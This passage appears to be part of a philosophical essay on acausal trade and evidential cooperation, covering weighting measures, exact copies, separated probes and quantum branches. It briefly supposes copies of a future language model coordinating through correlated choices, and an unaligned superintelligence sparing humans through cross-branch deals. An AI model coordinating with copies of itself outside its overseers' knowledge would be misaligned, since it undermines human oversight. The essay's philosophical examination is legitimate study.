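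Both sides can still gain from a deal if they disagree slightly about the rule. In another of Treutlein's examples, Alice has ten units of a resource and Bob has five. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal adds one to her payoff, whereas spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns. Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, for payoffs of 11.3 and 3.85. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each spends about 2.02 units on Bob's goal, for payoffs of 10.96 and 4.02. If Alice follows the first rule and Bob the second, they get about 11.13 and 3.93, so both still do better than without a deal.

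The two rules do little harm here because they recommend nearly the same thing. But a mismatch can do real harm when many divisions of labour would produce the same fair result. In one such case, also from Treutlein, the first player's choice gives the first player 2 and the second player −1, while the second player's choice gives each of them 0.5. Each choice could be part of a fair deal if the other player made the matching choice. Together, they leave the second player with −0.5, which is worse than no deal.

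### Where the weights come from

Even agents with the same rule will act differently if they weight the kinds of counterpart differently. In a finite world, the natural weight is a kind's expected share of the population. In an infinite world, two kinds may both have infinitely many members, and their shares are then undefined until someone specifies how to count. Half the whole numbers are even if you count them in the usual order. If you take two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on), you still reach every number eventually, but at every stage about a third of those counted are even. Choosing a measure is like choosing which order is the right one.

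Quantum mechanics comes closest to providing a measure. Each branch of the world has a weight, which physicists calculate by squaring a number called its amplitude. If an experiment has a two-thirds chance of one result and a one-third chance of another, the branches with those results have weights of two thirds and one third. The observed frequencies match these weights, whereas counting one branch for each result would give a half to each. The number of branches is also unclear, because branches have no sharp boundaries and physicists can divide the same process into more or fewer of them.

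People in every branch that split from ours could use this measure, since they inherited the same physics. The weight of a group of branches is well defined even when nobody can calculate it. But someone would have to predict a century of history to calculate the weight of all the branches since 1900 in which people came to prize granite spheres. Philosophers still dispute why an agent should care about branches in proportion to their weights. The tests confirm the weights as a guide to what we should expect to observe, but they don't establish how much we should care about people in other branches.

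Eternal inflation raises the harder problem of how to count what its endless bubbles contain, which cosmologists call the measure problem. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the total number of bubbles doubles every billion years. In each bubble, one civilisation with your values appears 10 billion years after the bubble forms, and one with different values appears after 13 billion years. If you count within each bubble, the two kinds are equally common. But if you count everything that has appeared by some date, your kind is eight times as common, however late that date is. This is because the number of bubbles doubles three times in three billion years, so eight times as many bubbles are old enough to contain your kind.

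The choice of count can determine whether you should make a deal, even though the bubbles and their inhabitants are the same in both cases. If G = 3 and L = 1, Treutlein's condition requires s to be below 3/4. Under the first count, s is 1/2, so the compromise benefits your values. Under the second, s is 8/9, so you should keep to your own goals.

Observation can rule out some measures. In models of eternal inflation, the number of bubbles grows so fast that counting observers up to a fixed time gives overwhelming weight to those who appear slightly earlier in their bubble's history. We should then expect to see a much younger universe than we do, so cosmologists have largely abandoned the simplest measure of this kind. Several other measures remain, and they may give different frequencies for each kind of distant civilisation.

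A third approach is to weight counterparts by length of description, halving the weight for each extra bit. This works even for universes with different laws, where physics provides no weights. But rewording reversed the ranking of the two counterparts who disagreed about the apple, and a change of language can do the same without using the word "not". Suppose one kind of counterpart wants granite spheres and another wants granite cubes. In a language that defines distance as the length of a straight line, "every point within one metre of the centre" describes a sphere. In a language that defines the distance between two points as the largest of their differences in length, breadth and height, the same phrase describes a cube.

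Each language can describe the other shape, but only by spelling out the other notion of distance. If the short description takes 20 bits and the longer one 26, speakers of the first language give sphere-lovers 64 times as much weight as cube-lovers, and speakers of the second reverse the ratio. A theorem limits the difference in description length to the length of a program that translates between the languages. But a translator of only 100 bits still allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. In ordinary prediction, observations eventually outweigh the difference, but an agent gets no observations from isolated counterparts.

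### A prior from our own physics

One sceptic in the LessWrong thread on trade across the multiverse concludes that there is no objective prior (a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence) over a mathematical multiverse, in which every mathematically consistent universe is real. A deal with such a universe benefits you only in a collection of worlds you have imagined, with weights you have chosen. The same deal does harm in other worlds you could equally have imagined.

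Another participant replied that the weights don't have to be objective. You could measure description length in a language based on the physics of our universe. That would favour universes like ours, which we know more about, so you would mostly be trading with agents in similar universes. These weights might not match the true distribution, if there is one. But if even a superintelligence here couldn't find that distribution, presumably many other agents can't either, so they aren't using it to make their deals. The sceptic accepted that the objection is much weaker when the probabilities come from actual physics, as they do for quantum branches.

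You have a reason beyond convenience to favour agents who share your physics, even if you think distant universes are just as real. Such agents are likely to choose a similar language, and so to give you about as much weight as you give them. Agents in a universe with very different laws would base their language on those laws and give you very little weight. Suppose you give the agents in that universe a weight of 0.2, and they give you 0.001. By Armstrong's rule, you would give them 0.2 and lose 0.02 by doing so. You would expect to receive 0.001 with probability 0.2, which is a hundredth of what you lost.

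Shared physics alone doesn't determine even the choice between the sphere and the cube, since people who know the same physics write it in different notations. It also can't settle the measure problem in eternal inflation, because the rival measures all start from the same physical theory.

Some conclusions hold whatever the weights are. Treutlein's theorem that everyone should maximise the same sum applies to any set of positive weights that the parties share. Similarly, a policy that benefits every kind of counterpart is better for the group than doing nothing under any weights. Suppose that one such policy gives three kinds of counterpart 3, 2 and 1, while a second policy gives them 9, −1 and −1. Whether the second policy is better for the group than the first does depend on the weights. If the second and third kinds have equal weight, the second policy is better once the first kind has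 more than about 29 per cent of the total.

This favours broad norms like Critch's over the wishes of particular partners, because a ban on needless destruction is more likely to suit everyone with appreciable weight than a demand for granite cubes is. But it doesn't show that you should sacrifice some of what you value for what everyone else wants. To decide that, you have to compare the weight of agents who share your values with the weight of the rest, and the choice of measure can reverse the answer, as it did with the bubbles. A universally welcome act is a safe choice under every measure only if it sacrifices nothing you value, and then you hardly need a deal to justify it.

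## Counterparts one has independent reason to expect

Most of the trouble with weights comes from agents whom nobody has particular reason to expect. A defender of acausal deals can restrict them to agents whose existence and reasoning can be inferred from ordinary evidence. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* recommends this and gives the example of distant agents that resemble our own future AI systems. You can work out an agent's code much more easily if you wrote the code of its ancestor.

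What this narrower position allows depends on the ordinary evidence you have about a counterpart. That evidence is strongest for an exact copy that you know someone made, and weakest for a civilisation that has no connection with yours.

### An exact copy

*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a version of the case of two copies in two rooms. You are one of the copies, and the other is so far away that not even light could carry news of either copy's choice to the other in time. Each room has a whiteboard, and whatever you write on yours, the copy writes on its own. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the boards differ, you would fail.

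All four conditions are easy to meet here. You know the copy exists because you know about the copying, and the copy knows about you in the same way. Dependence is 1. You also know the copy wants money for itself, which leaves you something to exchange. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains how identical agents can want different things. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still be on opposite sides if they live in different countries.

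You don't need to be certain that the copy still exists. An accident may have destroyed it since you parted, but with these payoffs you should pay as long as the chance that it survived is greater than one in a thousand. If it did survive, it has the same doubts about you and reaches the same conclusion.

You can test the dependence. Carlsmith suggests that after choosing, you could find an old, untouched copy of yourself, run it on the same inputs and watch it make the same choice. If you were unsure about a near-copy, you could run a thousand slightly altered versions and count how many chose the same way. This kind of check is missing when the counterpart is a stranger.

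Near-copies need such a check because logic no longer guarantees that they will agree. Carlsmith expects the choices to stay strongly correlated if one copy has a blue hat and the other a red one, or if the copying introduced small errors. A light telling you that your copy has already chosen could weaken the correlation more, since some people would decide that they could no longer affect its choice and keep the money. Causally isolated copies avoid this problem because no such signal can reach them. The correlation might also vanish if you practised with play money. With nothing at stake, you might choose by counting the letters in a sentence you had just made up, and a slight difference in psychology would soon lead you and a near-copy to press different buttons. Carlsmith thinks the correlation under the real incentives is the one that matters.

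In another version, the authorities change the copy's values, so that it wants paperclips while you want a flourishing society. Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate if the correlation and the gains are large enough. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that everyone should accept the argument that Alice can't find out what her analogues want until solid evidence points elsewhere. In this version, you have such evidence if you know how the authorities changed the copy.

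Copied AI systems could be in a similar position. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Chi Nguyen and a co-author, describes three hypothetical copies of a future language model whose prompts are identical except that each tells the copy which of the three it is. Each copy is itself an excellent model of the others, so it doesn't need to build one. The defender of the apple example also expects digital minds to be natural parties to acausal deals for this reason. But the example relies heavily on the prompt, which tells each copy that the others exist and face a similar choice. A copy working on an unrelated task would have to learn this another way.

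### A common designer or ancestor

Agents that differ can still share an origin. Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist would not take the brand, since taking it has no effect on what the other agent does. But if the two agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want both to have it. Even a causal decision theorist could agree with the ancestor, because the ancestor's act affects both descendants. The causal objection therefore doesn't apply to a designer who builds in the disposition to cooperate.

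Mystical brands don't exist, so Armstrong looks for a substitute in what the agents believe about each other. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the pairs of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if agents who both believe it make decisions that fit it. Suppose the two prisoners believe that they will choose alike. Each expects a million from paying and a thousand from keeping, so both pay, which confirms the belief. If they believe instead that they will choose differently, each expects nothing from paying and 1,001,000 from keeping, so both keep, which makes the belief false. An agent that follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then does whatever is best given that linking.

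An agent would have good reason to expect a counterpart with the same designer to follow this theory, while a stranger might not. The designer could also tell each agent about the other, or give each a copy of the other's program before they separate. Program equilibrium failed for isolated strangers because they had no chance to exchange code, but these agents would have had that chance.

Even if two agents share a decision theory, their decisions may not depend on each other. Suppose the universe contains either one philosopher or a trillion trillion of them, and each can bet on the larger number. An altruist should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the larger number is right, all the others win the same bet. A selfish philosopher should accept only even odds. Both may follow Armstrong's theory, but they would bet differently even if they believed they would bet alike,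 so there is no self-confirming linking between their decisions.

The smaller the differences between agents, the more they can count on deciding alike. In another of Armstrong's examples, a fair coin decides whether there will be one agent or two, all serving the same cause. Each can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if there are two. The expected gain to the cause is half of 2(1 − x) minus half of x, or 1 − 1.5x, so they should buy at any price below about 67 pence. Now give each agent an even chance of valuing the coupon at five pence extra, perhaps because it likes the colour. The agents can still count on deciding alike except at prices in a five-pence band above 67 pence. An agent doesn't know whether the other exists, but it can base the probability on the coin instead of making one up.

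Identical agents following the same strategy can't gain at each other's expense, but different agents can disagree about who should get most of the benefit. Armstrong doesn't solve this problem, and assumes that the agents have an agreed method of dividing the benefit. A designer could also provide that method, but agents with only a remote ancestor in common would have to find one for themselves.

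### Probes that lose contact

In 2026 a forum commenter described the following case, in which it would be "obviously foolish" to refuse even to consider an acausal deal.

1. Several factions on Earth fail to agree about what to do with space. They divide it up, and each sends out a probe run by an agent with that faction's values.
2. Each probe arrives and turns much of the nearby matter and energy into computers, at first only to work out how best to serve its faction.
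3. The agents use the computers to simulate one another.
4. They may also learn about one another's regions from old light. Because space is expanding, a probe can receive light that left a galaxy long ago even if nothing it sends now will ever get there.
5. Two of the agents conclude that each would do better in the other's place.
6. Neither can move, so each serves the other's values where it is, provided its simulations show that the other will probably do the same if the deal is on.

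Step 5 is easy to imagine. One agent may want a vast and mostly empty place of worship but be surrounded by dense sources of energy, while another wants computers everywhere but has little except empty space. Agents that evolved where they live would rarely be so poorly matched to their surroundings, because those surroundings helped shape what they want. But the factions chose the probes' values on Earth, so the places where the probes ended up did not shape those values.

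Before separation, each side could know how many probes there were, where they were going, what programs they ran and what they valued. This solves most of the selection problem, because the list of partners is short and nobody invented a partner in order to recommend a deal.

After separation, each agent can simulate the other by running the other's program forward, but the simulation may be wrong without the right inputs. Old light may show the stars in a region, but not what happened to the probe when it arrived, what it discovered or how it rebuilt its own mind. The other agent's decision also depends on its simulation of the first. Using proofs instead of simulations, as *Acausal normalcy* recommends, may not help, because a proof about the program at launch may not hold for whatever program replaced it.

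Suppose the other probe has a 95 per cent chance of having arrived and survived and, if it has, a 90 per cent chance of considering a deal. If d is 0.6, a deal is worth making when an agent would gain more than about twice what it gives up. Suppose also that each agent rebuilds its mind a hundred times, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a change that the other can't foresee, and that neither can tell which of its own changes the other failed to foresee. The chance that neither has had such a change is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent. If any such change removes the connection between their choices, d drops to about 0.08, and the gain has to be about fifteen times what the agent gives up. These figures are invented, but they show how small errors in prediction can ruin a deal between agents that began with nearly complete knowledge of each other.

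The factions could reduce the error by giving every probe a commitment before launch that it would keep however often it rebuilt itself. They would then be acting as Armstrong's common ancestor. The commenter admits that the story is set up to favour a deal, and finds it plausible that limits on simulation rule out deals across a multiverse.

### Other branches of your own history

People in other quantum branches, if there are any, share your past up to some moment and can reason about you the same way you reason about them. One participant in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* finds trade with them easier to imagine because they start from a similar point but can end up very different.

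Those two advantages rarely occur together. Someone in a branch that split off a minute ago will almost certainly choose as you do, but has nearly the same wants and resources. Suppose that p and k are both 1. If d is 0.99 for this branch and the benefit is half the cost, the expected gain is about half the cost, so there is no reason to deal. A branch that split off in 1900 might offer ten times the cost, but if d is 0.05, the expected gain is again half the cost. A branch in between, with a d of 0.5 and a benefit of four times the cost, would be worth dealing with, since the expected gain is twice the cost. But if you give the Everett interpretation only a 30 per cent chance of being true, this gain drops to 0.6 of the cost. Nobody knows whether any real branch combines d and benefit as favourably as this example.

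Another participant in the thread imagines acausal deals between branches where people build a superintelligence that shares human values and branches where they end up with one that doesn't, but is willing to make such deals. The successful branches would do something to further the other machines' goals, and in return those machines would keep some humans alive on a tiny share of their universe's resources. The participant calls this a "seriously disappointing consolation prize" and is not really convinced by the argument. Builders in a successful branch could at least study the designs they had nearly used, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each of the many machines that might have resulted.

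That choice would be easier if history had few possible outcomes. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* quotes a toy example from Richard Ngo, in which a deep study of psychology and sociology shows that a society spread across galaxies can turn out in only two ways. One puts individual happiness first, and the other meaningful relationships, even when they bring suffering. The leader of either would welcome a deal in which each society spent a tenth of its time on the other's values. If human history were so constrained, people in one branch could identify their counterparts from evidence about human beings, without following a century of events in detail.

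According to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, even causal decision theory might recommend something like ECL between quantum branches. One possible reason is that a resolution you make today can give all your later selves the same disposition, and so helps cause what happens in every branch that splits off tomorrow. This reason doesn't apply to branches that have already split off.

### An unrelated civilisation

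A civilisation beyond our horizon shares no designer with us, and no history since the early universe. We can infer its existence only from the size of space and the frequency of life, and our only reason to think it reasons as we do is the contested claim that good reasoning converges.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* grants that people today have almost no chance of working out the exact values of such a civilisation, but says we can still make broad guesses, for instance that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer. But you can't send resources to an isolated civilisation, and you can't infer from this guess what that civilisation would like you to do with your own. The advice that Nguyen and her co-author draw from such guesses is similarly general: to make future AI systems cooperative towards other values.

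| Counterpart | Existence | Mutual knowledge | Dependence | Choice of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | You know of the copying | It knows what you know | Same program and inputs | You know what it wants |
| Agent with the same designer | The designer's records | The designer can inform both | Strong if the designer built it in | The designer recorded its goals |
| Separated probe | Launch records, less the risk of accidents | Each knows the list of probes | Weakens as the agents change | A short list with known values |
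| Another quantum branch | Depends on a disputed interpretation | Shared history and physics | Weakens with time since the split | Hard, unless history has few outcomes |
| Unrelated civilisation | Depends on the size of space and the frequency of life | A guess that some such agents consider deals | Depends on whether reasoning converges | Broad guesses only |

### Does past contact concede the objection?

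A sceptic can point out that the best cases all rely on past causal contact. Somebody made the copy, wrote the programs or launched the probes. One reader of the story about the apple insisted that "acausal" excludes indirect as well as direct information, leaving only what pure reasoning can supply. By that standard these are not acausal deals, and the sceptic can say that they support the objection, since the agents' knowledge came from causes.

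The sceptic is right that the probes' knowledge of each other comes from past contact. But that contact supplies only the evidence that the counterpart exists, thinks about you and wants something. Once the probes have separated, neither can deliver anything to the other, check on it, punish it for cheating or otherwise affect what it does, so they still have no reason to cooperate unless a correlation between their choices can be a reason. The cases therefore refute the claim that causally isolated agents can never know enough to make a deal, but they leave open whether agents with no common past can.

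Defenders reply that separation is a matter of degree. One forum commenter considers complete separation an extreme case and sees the same reasoning in ordinary trade. Another gives the example of a vending machine. The owner installs it because he predicts that people will buy, and they put money in because they predict that it will work. The comparison shows that a prediction can be enough to start a trade. But a probe never finds out if it has predicted badly, whereas the owner soon can from his sales.

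The defenders are right that past contact comes in degrees. Even the unrelated civilisation shares an early universe with us, if it is in the same space. The cases differ in how much the common past determined. The copying determined everything about the copy, while the launch determined the probes' values but not their later thoughts. The early universe determined what the laws of physics allow almost everywhere, but not what anyone would want. Only a universe with its own laws and no past in common with ours differs in kind.

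The evidence weakens gradually from copies to strangers, so a good case for dealing with a copy doesn't carry over to a stranger. Dependence is the first condition to weaken, as the probes rebuild themselves or the branches grow apart. The case for a deal with the unrelated civilisation fails because, although its existence is much easier to defend, nobody has a well-supported estimate of dependence or knows what the civilisation would want. People alive today have no exact copies and have launched no such probes, so other branches of their own history are the best counterparts they can claim.
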